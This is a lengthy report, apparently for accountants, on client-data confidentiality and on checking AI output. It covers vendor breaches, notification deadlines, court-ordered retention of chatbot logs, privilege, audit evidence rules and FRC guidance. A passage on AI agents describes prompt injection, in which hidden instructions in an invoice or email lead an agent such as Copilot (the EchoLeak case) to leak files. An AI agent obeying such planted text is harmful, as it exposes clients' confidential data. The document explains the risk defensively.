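Bloomberg Law's *Bank of America, Ernst & Young Pay $2.5 Million in MOVEit Case* (2026) reported that EY and the bank agreed in April 2026 to be jointly responsible for a $2.5 million settlement. The deal, which needed court approval, covers about 198,000 people and works out to roughly $13 each. They can claim their losses or a $100 payment, plus two years of credit monitoring, according to Law360's *BofA, EY Strike $2.5M Deal To Settle MOVEit Breach Claims* (2026). The settlement class is more than six times as large as the number EY gave Maine, so early counts may be a poor guide to a breach's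 scale. Attackers' figures are no better, since SC Media reported that Cl0p claimed to have 3 gigabytes of EY's data, while Going Concern repeated a claim of 3 terabytes, a thousand times as much.

It is debatable whether EY breached its duty of confidentiality. The IESBA Code requires reasonable steps and the AICPA Code requires reasonable assurance, and neither holds an accountant responsible for every flaw in a supplier's product. A settlement does not establish fault. But a firm controls how much client data it leaves in a supplier's system and for how long.

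In 2026 EY lost client data through an outside company's platform. EY's IT staff use the platform to handle support requests from colleagues who do tax work, and those requests can include client tax documents, according to Going Concern's *EY’s Latest Data Breach Comes With a Fun New Game* (2026). Intruders had access from 28 March to 12 April, as TechRadar's *Ernst & Young reveals data breach following hack on support system* reported. EY noticed unusual activity on 23 April and began notifying people on 13 July. It has not published how many people were affected, but ComplexDiscovery used filings in four states to put the minimum above 1,866 and thinks the true number is far larger. A group called ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and said it had also reached other EY systems, which EY has not confirmed.

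Chat logs resemble support tickets in that an employee attaches a client's document to get help with a task, and a copy stays in a system that nobody designed as a client archive. Checking the AI vendor's main storage is not enough if its support desk also keeps the files that customers send with complaints.

Misconfiguration is more clearly the fault of whoever runs the system. In 2025 the security company Neo Security found a 4-terabyte backup of an EY database on Microsoft's cloud, open to anyone on the internet. Its researchers read only the first 1,000 bytes, enough to see that the file was not encrypted (Paganini, 2025, *EY Exposes 4TB SQL Server Backup Publicly on Microsoft Azure*). EY took a week to fix the problem fully (TechRadar, *EY reportedly leaked a massive 4TB database online*). EY said that the backup belonged to a company EY Italy had acquired and that the incident affected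 no client information. The researchers could not check this because they had not downloaded the rest of the file.

Small firms face the same risk. At Salling Madeley, a CPA firm in Texas, one click on an emailed link led to a breach that exposed 40 clients' tax information, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2025).

### Who must be told, and how quickly

US state laws generally require the organization that owns the data to notify the people affected, and a supplier that holds the data to notify the owner. The accountant may be the owner or the supplier. EY wrote to the bank's customers itself, but Easterly Government Properties, a property company that used EY for tax services, sent its own notices about an incident at EY. Easterly reported the incident to Massachusetts in June 2026, according to *Easterly Properties Data Breach*, a page on ClaimDepot, which tracks legal claims. The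 notices did not give the date of the incident, so it may not be the theft from EY's support platform.

The deadlines come from statutes and agencies rather than from the ethics codes. These are some of the main ones for accountants:

| Source | Who must report | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Safeguards Rule | A tax preparer, if someone obtains unencrypted data on at least 500 consumers without authorization | The FTC | Within 30 days of discovery |
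| IRS guidance | A tax professional who suffers a theft of client data | The IRS's local liaison | Immediately |
| Maine law | The organization responsible for the data | Affected residents and the state | Within 30 days of knowing about the breach and its scope |
| UK and EU data protection law | The organization that decides why and how to use the data | The regulator, and individuals if the risk to them is high | 72 hours for the regulator, unless a risk to individuals is unlikely |
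| UK and EU data protection law | A vendor that processes the data for that organization | The organization | Without undue delay |

Notice of a breach can lawfully arrive long after the theft. Maine sets a 30-day limit, but the 30 days start only when the organization has worked out the scope of the breach, so a slow investigation postpones the deadline (ThinkAdvisor, 2023). Sax, a New Jersey accounting firm, detected suspicious activity in August 2024 and began notifying people in December 2025, almost 16 months later. The breach affected at least 228,876 people, according to ClaimDepot's *Sax Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Info of 228,876 Individuals Nationwide* (2025).

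When thieves steal chats from an AI vendor, there is an extra investigation. The vendor has to work out which customers' chats they took, and then each accounting firm has to work out which of its clients appear in them. A firm that keeps no record of what its staff uploaded may have to rely on the vendor's copy to find out whom to warn.

### Court orders against the AI vendor

A court can make a vendor keep data it promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's work without paying for it. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, so the newspaper could search them for evidence. Rubenfeld and Whitford (2025) reported in *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms* that a more senior judge, Sidney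 Stein, upheld the order in June, and that it covered chats users had marked for deletion.

The order's effect on an accounting firm depended on which product the firm had bought. According to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and companies that connected their software to OpenAI's models on ordinary terms. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version, or customers whose agreements prevented OpenAI from storing their data. Team was a plan for businesses, so the order covered a small firm that had bought it to protect client data, just as it covered someone with a free account.

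Suppose a bookkeeper with a Team account had deleted the bakery's ledger on 1 June 2025. OpenAI would normally have erased it by 1 July. Under the order, it had to keep the ledger in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. Its duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September. Wang's order of 9 October confirmed this but made exceptions for some logs, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. OpenAI said in October that it would continue to store some user data dating from April to September 2025, though it no longer had to keep conversations from the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. The bakery's ledger could therefore still have been in storage months after the bookkeeper deleted it.

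The newspapers suing OpenAI also won access to some chats. The Times asked for 120 million logs and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder (2025). OpenAI later resisted handing over all 20 million, arguing that 99.99% of them were irrelevant to the case. Wang ordered it to hand them over in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. She relied on the removal of identifying details and on a protective order limiting how the parties can use the material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). A district judge affirmed her rulings in January 2026, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Can’t Escape Production Of 20M Chat Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

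These safeguards probably protect most users well, but they do less for a client's ledger, which can identify the business even without its name.

Neither the accountant nor the vendor clearly breaches a duty when this happens. The vendor is obeying a court, which its terms normally allow, and the accountant shared the ledger lawfully and did nothing further. However, if the firm's engagement letter promised the bakery that every copy would be deleted within 30 days, that promise became false in May 2025. Accountants must not knowingly leave a client with misleading information, so the firm should then correct the statement. It can avoid the problem by promising deletion "unless the law requires longer storage".

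Court orders against a vendor also remove a protection that clients usually have. An accountant who receives a subpoena for the bakery's records can usually warn the owner, who may ask the court to narrow it. If the subpoena goes to the vendor, the accountant may never hear of it. The IRS must normally notify a taxpayer when it summons the taxpayer's records from someone else, but private litigants in an unrelated copyright case have no such duty. A firm can ask for a contract term requiring the vendor to report legal demands for the firm's data when the law allows.

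### Losing legal privilege

Legal privilege lets a person refuse to reveal certain communications, even to a court. US federal law has no general privilege for what clients tell their accountants, but it has two limited protections that using an AI tool might destroy.

Section 7525 of the Internal Revenue Code, which Congress added in 1998, covers tax advice from a CPA or another practitioner authorized to appear before the IRS. It protects only communications that would be privileged if the adviser were a lawyer. Clients can use it only in noncriminal tax matters before the IRS or in federal court against the government, not in private lawsuits. It does not cover written promotion of tax shelters, and courts have generally refused to extend it to return preparation. If the bakery's owner asks a CPA whether a partnership loss is deductible, section 7525 may protect the answer, but it would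 not protect the wage statement the owner sends for the return.

The other protection comes from *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 appeals court decision about an accountant who worked for a law firm. The court compared the accountant to an interpreter who helps a lawyer understand a client speaking a foreign language. What the client tells the accountant is privileged if the purpose is to get legal advice from the lawyer, but not if the client wants the accountant's own advice.

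Both protections depend on confidentiality, so it matters whether putting privileged material into an AI tool counts as disclosing it to an outsider. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York addressed this question for a publicly available chatbot in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), which appeared to be the first US ruling on it. Heppner, a company executive, faced charges that included securities fraud and making false statements to auditors. After a grand jury subpoenaed him, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on his possible defense and later shared them with his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 of these documents when it arrested him, and the government asked to read them.

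Rakoff allowed it. The attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and he found that the documents failed at least two parts of that test:

- Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim.
- The chats were not confidential, because the privacy policy let Anthropic train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators.
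- Heppner had probably not sought legal advice from Claude, which tells users that it cannot give any. Rakoff considered this a closer question because Heppner said he wanted to prepare for talking to his lawyers.

Sending the documents to the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff also held that the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, did not cover the reports because Heppner's lawyers had neither written nor requested them.

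Heppner's lawyers said that some of what he typed into Claude came from their advice. Rakoff answered in a footnote that even if this information had been privileged, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as he would have by telling anyone else. If other judges agree, a client who pastes a CPA's privileged tax memo into a consumer chatbot to get a simpler explanation could lose the memo's privilege.

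The law firm Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that commentators have overstated the decision, which applied ordinary privilege rules to particular facts. There are good reasons to agree. One trial judge made the ruling, and it does not bind other courts. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs it with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which protected AI-assisted work product. Lawyers also keep privileged documents with email and cloud companies, and courts do not usually treat that as a waiver. Rakoff dismissed the comparison with cloud software, correctly noting that using such software does not create privilege, but this does not explain why using it should destroy privilege that already exists. The AI tool's privacy policy is a better way to distinguish it from cloud software. A business contract that bars training and limits disclosure would remove much of the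 basis for his finding on confidentiality, though it would not make the AI a lawyer.

Rakoff also suggested that the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, because Claude might then have resembled an accountant under *Kovel*. An accountant who assists a lawyer should therefore get the lawyer's written instruction before using AI on the case, and should use only a tool whose terms keep the material confidential. Courts have not settled whether these steps are enough to preserve privilege.

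A client's signed consent allows the accountant to disclose data under the ethics codes and section 7216, but it can also put privilege at risk, because voluntary disclosure to an outsider is the usual way to waive it. If a client authorizes the firm to send "all tax information" to an AI vendor, the IRS could argue that the client waived the protection of section 7525. Firms can reduce this risk by excluding privileged advice from general consents and consulting a lawyer before uploading any.

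The client holds the privilege, and in Heppner's case the client caused the loss himself, so no professional breached a duty. An accountant who uploaded a privileged memo without permission would breach confidentiality, and one who never considered privilege might also fall short on competence. No data-breach statute sets a deadline for reporting a loss of privilege. The accountant should tell the client and any lawyer involved at once, because courts reviewing accidental disclosures often look at how quickly the holder tried to retrieve the material.

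### AI agents with access to mail and files

A chatbot's answer goes back to the person who asked, but an agent can send information elsewhere. Suppose a firm gives an agent access to its email and client folders so it can ask clients for missing documents. Two clients have similar names, and the agent emails one client's payroll file to the other. People make this mistake too, but an agent could repeat it in hundreds of emails before anyone notices.

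An agent may also obey someone outside the firm. A language model receives both its user's request and the documents it reads as text, so it may follow instructions in a document as if they came from the user. A supplier's invoice could contain instructions, invisible to a human reader, to send other files to an outside address. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could have used an ordinary-looking email to make Copilot leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

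Thieves can also steal an agent's credentials and use them without going through the agent. Software that connects to a mailbox or a file store usually holds an access token, a digital key that works without a password. In August 2025 Salesloft, whose AI chatbot helps companies handle sales inquiries, disclosed a security problem that turned out to involve the mass theft of such tokens. Salesloft says it has more than 5,000 customers. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Google warned that the hackers had also taken tokens for hundreds of services that customers can connect to Salesloft, including Google Workspace, Slack and Microsoft's cloud, and companies raced to cancel the stolen tokens. An accounting firm's agent would hold similar tokens, possibly for every client's folder.

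The firm is responsible for a misdirected file, because the bakery's consent to an AI agent does not let another client see its payroll. Whoever plants a malicious instruction for the agent commits a crime, but the firm may still have failed to take reasonable steps if the agent could open far more files than its task required. With US tax data, sending 20 wage statements to the wrong clients could cost $5,000 in civil penalties under section 6713, even if the error was accidental. A firm that gave an untested agent unrestricted use of its mailboxes might also struggle to show that it was not reckless, which could expose it to prosecution under section 7216.

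Sending a file to the wrong client, even by accident, also counts as a personal data breach under UK and EU law, so the 72-hour deadline can apply. Whether US state laws apply depends more on what the file contains, and a Social Security number is usually enough. In either case the firm should tell the affected client and ask the recipient to delete the file.

Lockton's *Accountants*, guidance from an insurance broker, advises firms to set up procedures for reporting AI incidents to senior staff. If an incident involves an AI agent, those staff need a log of the files it opened and the messages it sent. Without that log, the firm may have to warn every client whose data the agent could have reached.

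## How accountants must check AI output

A firm that protects a client's data can still harm the client by passing on a wrong answer. Suppose the bookkeeper uploads the bakery's ledger and asks the chatbot to find duplicate payments, and it reports none. The bookkeeper must decide whether to believe it and is responsible for that decision, however much of the work the tool did. The IESBA Code sets a general test for relying on a tool but does not specify how much checking to do. Auditors have stricter rules on evidence, and the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) gives detailed advice on how to meet them when a model does part of the work.

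### An inquiring mind and a skeptical one

Accountants who apply the Code's conceptual framework must have an inquiring mind. According to IRBA's *Technology-related Revisions* (2023), which carries the Code's wording into South African rules, this means considering the source, relevance and sufficiency of information and staying alert to the need to investigate further. Accountants might ask whether something relevant is missing, or whether the information conflicts with what they expected.

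Suppose the bakery's flour supplier phoned in May to say it had received the same payment twice. The chatbot's answer conflicts with that call, so the bookkeeper should look up the invoice. Confirming that the chatbot covered all twelve months would be sensible even without the call, because a model can lose detail from a long file.

Auditors and other assurance providers must also exercise professional skepticism, both about the evidence and about what an AI tool drafts from it. An auditor who reads an AI summary of a loan agreement still has to ask whether the agreement is genuine and complete, and also whether the summary matches it.

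The Code lists eight biases that can distort judgment, and an AI draft can trigger others on the list besides automation bias. Anchoring bias is the tendency to judge later information against whatever came first, and an accountant who starts from a draft sees the tool's figure first. Confirmation bias makes people give more weight to information that supports what they already believe, such as an answer to a prompt that asked only for support for that belief. The Code suggests expert advice, consultation with others and training as remedies, but these help little while someone is reading a fluent draft late in the day.

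More practically, the FRC says a reviewer may form an independent view of some or all of the output and compare the two. For example, an auditor with an AI-generated list of the risks in a company's accounts could write their own list, ideally before opening the tool's.

### Whether the use suits the purpose

The main rule on AI output is paragraph R320.11 of the Code, which requires an accountant who intends to use the output of technology to determine whether that use is appropriate for the intended purpose. The accountant has to judge the use as well as the tool. For example, a chatbot might explain a break clause well but still be a poor choice for reading hundreds of leases.

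Suppose an auditor wants an AI tool to read the 600 shop leases of a US-listed retail chain and extract each one's rent, length and extension options. The Code lists eight factors to consider, and the table has a question about this tool for each.

| Factor in the Code | Question about the lease tool |
|---|---|
| Nature of the activity | Will it copy rents and dates, or judge whether the retailer is likely to extend? |
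| Expected use and extent of reliance | Will its figures serve as audit evidence, or only help the auditor choose which leases to read? |
| Ability to understand, use and explain it, directly or through an expert | Can anyone on the team explain which clauses it handles badly? |
| Testing for the purpose | Did anyone test it on leases, including scanned and amended ones? |
| Prior experience and general acceptance | How did it perform last year, and do other auditors use it this way? |
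| The firm's oversight of its design, upkeep and updates | Who rechecks it when the vendor changes the model? |
| Controls over its use | Who may use it, and who supervises them? |
| Appropriateness of the inputs | Are the scans legible, and did the retailer supply every lease? |

The Code does not weight the factors or set a pass mark. Another consideration under the Code is whether accountants can get the necessary information from their position in the firm. Trainees often cannot, since a central team may hold the test results. They would be sensible to ask for the results, or for a supervisor's decision, before relying on the tool.

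A parallel rule covers the work of human experts, but its factors are different, including the expert's reputation and whether the expert has to follow professional and ethics standards. A careless property valuer can lose a license, which gives the accountant some reason to trust the valuer's work. Because a model has no license, the accountant has to rely on testing and oversight instead.

Failing to meet these conditions is an ethical problem under the Code as well as a technical one. The Code treats inadequate data, an unsuitable tool or an accountant's lack of expertise as possible self-interest threats, presumably because the accountant saves time by going ahead anyway. American tax practitioners have a similar duty to verify AI output under Circular 230's due diligence rule.

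### Seven characteristics that affect checking

The July paper by IESBA's staff, *Emerging Technologies* (2026), approaches the problem through the characteristics of technologies rather than individual products. ICAEW's *Seven ways technology can challenge ethics* (2026), from the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains the seven characteristics:

- opacity, which makes errors and built-in assumptions harder to see
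- non-determinism, where similar or identical inputs produce different outputs
- data dependence, where the output is only as good as the data
- perpetual adaptivity, where behavior changes in response to inputs, feedback or conditions
- autonomy, where the system operates with little human oversight
- scalability, which can spread one error or bias across a large volume of work
- speed, which can leave people too little time to oversee the system

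Some checking habits that accountants formed with spreadsheets are less reliable with AI. A formula that gives the right answer once gives it every time, so checking one row tells the reviewer a lot about the whole column. A language model may read a lease correctly one day and misread it the next. The reviewer therefore has to check the saved output that the firm will rely on, because a fresh run might hide the error. Last year's test results can also go out of date. ICAEW cites model drift, which is a decline in a model's accuracy, and updates that a supplier makes without full transparency.

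Under the paper's standard, an accountant must have or obtain enough understanding of a tool to evaluate whether its use is appropriate and whether to rely on its output. Read with the factors above, this modest standard seems to require knowing how the tool performs and where it fails, which an accountant can learn without knowing how a neural network works.

The paper covers AI alongside blockchain, quantum computing and other technologies, so it barely covers reviewing a model's draft. Slides by IESBA (2026) scheduled a follow-up on AI for the same year, but it does not appear to have come out by early December. For auditors, IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* lists a guide on using and overseeing AI tools during an engagement, due in April or May 2027.

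### What makes audit evidence good enough

Auditors of US-listed companies must follow the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, which requires audit evidence to be both sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and auditors need more where the risk of error is higher. Appropriateness is the quality of that evidence, meaning its reliability and its relevance to the claim being tested. Collecting more evidence does not make up for poor quality.

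The standard generally treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. It also treats original documents as more reliable than copies or scans, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion.

AS 1105 contains no rule on where an AI extract belongs in the ranking of evidence by reliability. The lease is good evidence because the landlord signed it too. The rent figure the tool extracts is a converted copy of information in the lease, so it seems right to treat it like a scan and check what controls applied to the conversion. The model's assurances that the figure is correct add almost nothing. Under AS 1105, asking a company's staff is never sufficient evidence by itself for a conclusion about a control, and an auditor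 who asks a chatbot "are you sure?" should give its reply no more weight than an answer from staff.

When two pieces of evidence conflict, or the auditor doubts one of them, the auditor must do the work needed to resolve the matter and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. If the tool lists a lease term as seven years and the retailer's records list it as five, the auditor has to read the lease. Following this rule every time is a good defense against automation bias, but only for conflicts the auditor discovers.

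Auditors can test every item in an account, pick specific items or take a sample. AS 1105 gives effective automation as one reason to test everything, which makes AI attractive. But under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, the standard on responding to risk, doing more of a procedure cannot address a risk unless the evidence it produces is reliable and relevant. If a tool tends to miss extension options, running it on 600 leases instead of 60 does not reduce the risk that the auditor will miss them.

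### The PCAOB's rules on technology-assisted analysis

The PCAOB amended both standards in June 2024 to address technology-assisted analysis, which means analyzing electronic information with software tools. The SEC approved the changes that August in its *Order Granting Approval of Amendments* (2024). According to the PCAOB, they apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so companies with calendar fiscal years will first be affected in their 2026 audits.

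The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) gives the board's reasons for the amendments. Inspectors had found that some auditors failed to evaluate whether data from the company was reliable, or to deal properly with items their software had flagged. Other auditors avoided the software because they were unsure what the rules allowed. One investor group wanted the board to require some tools, but the board considered that outside the project's scope.

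The following changes matter most for someone using an AI tool. An auditor who identifies items for further investigation must determine whether they indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls, individually or together. This is hard when software returns hundreds of exceptions. An auditor who tests only specific items must also consider whether the remaining ones could contain a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to readers of the accounts. If there is a reasonable possibility of one, the auditor must test further.

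The third concerns electronic information that the company received from outsiders and passed to the auditor, which probably includes scanned leases from landlords. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and must test either whether the company modified it or the controls over it. The board relaxed this requirement in a September 2025 policy statement (PCAOB, 2025). According to the Center for Audit Quality (2025), which represents US audit firms, inspectors will not object to an auditor skipping the separate testing if the auditor concludes there is "no more than a remote possibility" of a modification that makes the information unreliable.

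The PCAOB said that the amendments do not address issues specific to AI. A lease-reading model still seems to fall within them, because the board's definition of a tool includes software that generates information to aid an auditor's judgment. The board's rules therefore cover the exceptions a model flags and the quality of the documents put into it, but none specifically addresses model output that includes a clause missing from the lease.

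### Three risks and five faults

The FRC's guidance fills much of that gap for UK auditors, though it isn't binding. According to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, it is written for the central teams that build audit tools, and a working group with members from eight audit firms helped develop it. Their involvement probably makes the guidance realistic about how firms work, but it also means that firms had a say in guidance on how much review they need.

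The FRC divides the risks to audit quality into three:

- the output is deficient
- the output is sound, but an auditor misuses it
- the firm's method fails to meet auditing standards, even with sound output that staff use as instructed

An auditor using a tool that checks whether contracts contain leases and summarizes those parts could easily mistake the output for a summary of the whole contract, and never look for other obligations that belong in the accounts. The firm's method is risky mainly because AI can cover every item in an account while providing weaker evidence about each. A firm may accept this if it does not overstate how persuasive the evidence is and the audit as a whole still meets the standards.

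A language model's output can be deficient in five ways. The table illustrates them with one of the retailer's leases, which costs $10,000 a month for five years and gives the retailer an option to extend for five more.

| Fault | What the tool's summary might contain |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Three rent-free months that the lease never mentions |
| Omission | No mention of the option to extend |
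| Distortion | An obligation to extend instead of an option |
| Faulty reasoning | A conclusion that the retailer will leave after five years because it has not yet used the option |
| Inconsistency | A five-year lease in one paragraph and a four-year lease in the next |

The omission could lead the company to understate its lease liability. Companies generally have to record a liability for future rent, including rent for an extension that they are reasonably certain to use. Before discounting, that rent is $600,000 for five years and $1.2 million for ten. Omissions are also the hardest fault to find by reading the output. A reviewer who looks for the rent-free months in the lease will see that they aren't there, but the output has no mention of the extension option to prompt a similar check.

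The FRC attributes these faults to limits in how models work, including their dependence on training data and the limited amount of text they can consider at once. It also says that models lack true understanding of meaning. That claim is contestable, but the advice doesn't depend on it, because a firm can observe and count the faults either way.

### What agents add

All of these faults can occur at every step of an agent's work. Typically, one model, the orchestrator, interprets the goal, plans the work, directs the other components and combines their results. It may leave out part of the goal at the start, or attribute a conclusion to a component that never reached it. During a long task, the system may repeatedly compress its instructions to save space, and the goal can gradually change as it does.

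Errors can also grow as they pass between components, which the FRC calls amplification. The FRC separately warns that information can become distorted over many steps even if every component works properly. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time, and no step catches another's mistakes, the whole chain is right only about 82% of the time.

The usual protection is a human in the loop, a person who directs, authorizes or reviews the system's actions or outputs while it runs. With an agent, that person often acts at control points, such as when the agent requests permission to continue or to use a particular tool. The FRC lists these decisions as a source of risk as well as a protection. Someone who approves a step without understanding the task, or because the agent has been right so far, can cause a faulty output.

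### Four ways to reduce the risk

The FRC groups the remedies for deficient output into four kinds. Firms can combine them in different proportions, because more of one may justify less of another.

Checking starts with system design. Developers can break a task into smaller ones, make the model cite its source for each statement and pass arithmetic to a calculator. They can also have a second model review the work, ideally a different one, since two copies of the same model may miss the same errors.

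Certification means testing a tool on ordinary cases, unusual cases and cases that target its known weaknesses before staff rely on it for a particular use. It matters more for AI than for older software because an audit firm usually can't see what data a vendor used to train its model.

Education and governance cover when and how staff use a tool. A firm might train staff on the errors it saw in testing, or require them to use prompts from a tested library.

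Checks on AI output also include human review and oversight. Reviewers need to be competent enough to spot likely faults, and they should ask whether the output is complete, accurate, consistent and in line with what they know about the company.

A firm's central tests of an AI tool are a fair guide to what staff will get if the firm fixes the prompts, but a weaker guide if staff write their own, as most people do with a chatbot. Review may then need to be more extensive, so an accountant who asks Copilot a question in their own words should check the answer more carefully than one who presses a button in a tested tool.

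### The FRC's contract example, step by step

In one of the FRC's two worked examples, an audit firm wants to test whether a company recorded its revenue correctly. Auditors usually test a sample of contracts. The firm builds an AI tool to direct them to the riskiest ones.

1. The auditor uploads the contracts. The tool splits them into passages and gives each passage a fixed identifier, so that it can cite them.
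2. Following a prewritten prompt, a language model extracts content that may indicate risk. Some signs are unambiguous, such as a refund term or a contract that exceeds a set length.
3. The model evaluates the extracts that need judgment, such as whether the company has made one promise to the customer or several. Each question has its own prompt, and the model can consult the firm's technical material.
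4. A calculating component combines the signs into a risk score for each contract.
5. The auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold, and can see which signs the tool found in it.

The model first extracts information from the contracts and then evaluates it. This gives it less to do at once and lets a person step in at either point. Its prompt tells it to refer uncertain cases to the auditor. The firm tests each prompt separately, then the whole tool on contracts from different industries, including deliberately ambiguous ones. Specialists set the weights and the threshold for sending a contract to the auditor. A lower threshold sends more contracts to the auditor, which catches more of the risky ones but takes longer.

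The auditor considers whether the results fit what they know about the company and watches for signs of problems while testing the selected contracts, but nobody checks every classification. Because people do not routinely correct the tool during audits, the FRC considers its performance in testing a good guide to its performance on real audits. The audit file records that the auditor used the tool, why its use was appropriate, which contracts it selected and what testing followed.

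This design is sensible but has two weak points. First, it depends partly on the model detecting its own uncertainty, and the FRC warns that these tools can sound confident when they are wrong. Second, test results are a good guide to the tool's performance only if the company's contracts resemble the ones in the tests. A firm that certified the tool on software and retail contracts would know little about how it handles a shipbuilder's contracts.

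An American auditor who used the same tool would be testing specific items under AS 1105. The results would apply only to the selected contracts, so the auditor could not use them to make an estimate for the rest. The auditor would have to consider separately whether the unselected contracts might contain a material misstatement. In the FRC's example, auditors have the lighter duty of staying alert for signs of such a misstatement.

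### What a clean check of 60 leases proves

Neither regulator specifies how many items to review, but simple arithmetic shows what reviewing a given number can achieve. Suppose the tool misreads 12 of the retailer's 600 leases (2%), and the auditor checks the tool's output against 60 leases chosen at random.

The auditor will leave 540 leases unchecked. The chance that the first misread lease is among them is 540 in 600. If it is, 539 unchecked places remain among the other 599 leases, so the chance for the next one is 539 in 599, and so on for all 12. The check finds nothing wrong if every misread lease escapes it:

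P(no errors found) = 540/600 × 539/599 × … × 529/589 ≈ 0.279

If a tool got 12 leases wrong, an auditor who checks a tenth of the leases has about a 28% chance of finding no errors. The table gives the chance for other sample sizes and the time each would take at 20 minutes per lease.

| Leases checked | Chance of finding none of the 12 errors | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 54% | 10 hours |
| 60 | 28% | 20 hours |
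| 132 | 5% | 44 hours |
| 200 | 0.7% | 67 hours |
| 600 | 0% | 200 hours |

These figures hold only if the reviewer notices every error in the leases they check. A reviewer who catches four out of five errors would find none in the 60 leases about 36% of the time.

If the tool had misread 28 or more of the leases, a check of 60 would come back clean less than 5% of the time. After a clean check, the auditor can therefore be fairly confident that there are no more than 27 errors, or 4.5% of the leases. Whether that is good enough depends on how much money the errors could involve, since one error on a flagship store might matter more than 27 on market kiosks. Auditors can account for this by reading all the largest leases and a random sample of the rest.

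Knowing how the tool fails also helps. Suppose 50 of the 600 leases have later amendments, and all 12 errors are among them because the tool ignores amendments. A random check of 20 of those 50 would miss all 12 errors less than once in a thousand times. This check takes a third as long as the original and is far more likely to find an error, but the auditor must already suspect that the tool mishandles amendments, perhaps from the results of the firm's testing.

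The most likely outcome of the original check, at 38%, is exactly one error. Correcting only that lease leaves 11 others wrong. One error in 60 suggests about ten in 600. Software tends to repeat its errors, so the auditor should find out why the tool made the mistake and check other leases with the same feature.

### If someone must check everything, why delegate?

Reading all 600 leases takes 200 hours, and the tool was supposed to do that work. If skepticism required the auditor to reread them all, the firm would pay for the software and save nothing. Worse, staff who see the checking as pointless may start to skip it.

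The FRC does sometimes accept full re-checking. In its other worked example, a tool summarizes a company's board minutes, and the auditor must still read the minutes. The firm considered a more complex system that might have allowed a lighter review, but it doubted that current models would be consistent enough and judged that having someone read the minutes was a more efficient way to gain confidence. The summary still improves the audit because it points the auditor to what matters and may reveal themes that a single reading would miss, but it would not save the hours a firm might have hoped for.

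For larger jobs, the FRC doesn't expect anyone to redo all of the AI's work. How much to review depends on the risk that remains after design, testing and training, and on how much harm an undetected error could do. A firm may accept a higher risk of faulty output if the procedure as a whole reduces the risk of a wrong audit opinion by more than the alternatives would.

The lease example shows why this can be reasonable. An auditor who might otherwise read 60 leases and never open the other 540 can read the same 60 and also have the tool's imperfect reading of the rest. That gives the auditor more evidence, as long as nobody treats the tool's readings as equal to the auditor's own.

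If the tool reads the leases without seeing the retailer's own records, the auditor can compare the two sets of figures and open every lease where they differ. Most of the 12 misreadings would then show up as false alarms, which would take about four hours to check. The comparison would miss errors that the tool and the retailer both make, such as overlooking the same extension option. The auditor still needs a random check to find these, but far fewer errors would remain by then.

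A bookkeeper who uses the tool to create the retailer's lease records has no second set of figures to check them against. Every misreading goes into the accounts unless someone finds it in review, so the 28% applies in full. The same tool with the same error rate therefore needs much more checking in bookkeeping than in an audit with good independent records, although auditors have stricter rules.

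Citations can make checking AI output quicker than redoing the work. If the tool gives the lease clause number for each rent figure, confirming a figure may take two minutes instead of 20. But this only catches errors in the figures the tool reported. To find omissions, someone has to read the parts of the lease it didn't cite, and a firm that counts only the two-minute checks will overestimate the time it has saved.

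Full re-checking also makes sense during a pilot. The FRC notes that when firms release a tool to a few teams before certifying it, those teams often carry out the traditional procedure in full alongside it. This doubles the work, but the firm learns how often the tool is wrong and on which documents, so it can decide how much review is enough later. If the vendor changes the model enough to alter its performance, the firm may have to repeat some of those tests.

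## Measured errors of AI tools and of the people who review them

A firm that pilots an AI tool learns how often the tool is wrong but has little reason to publish the result. Academic researchers have begun to publish tests of AI tools and of the auditors who use them. The tests of tools are recent and fairly precise, but most of the experiments on auditors involve older technology, so combining the two sets of results takes some inference.

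### Six invented audits

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on work that audit firms usually give to junior staff. The agents had to complete workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record their tests, evidence and conclusions.

Real client files are confidential, so the researchers wrote software that invents a company and its records. The software treats the company as a network of about 250 linked quantities. In a simplified example, the company's industry determines the likely ranges for its revenue and for the share of revenue it spends on payroll, and the software multiplies revenue by that share to get the payroll figure. Some of the ranges come from real audit statistics, which the researchers protected with differential privacy. Auditors contributed more than 1,100 hours, including several rounds of checking for implausible figures and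 missing documents.

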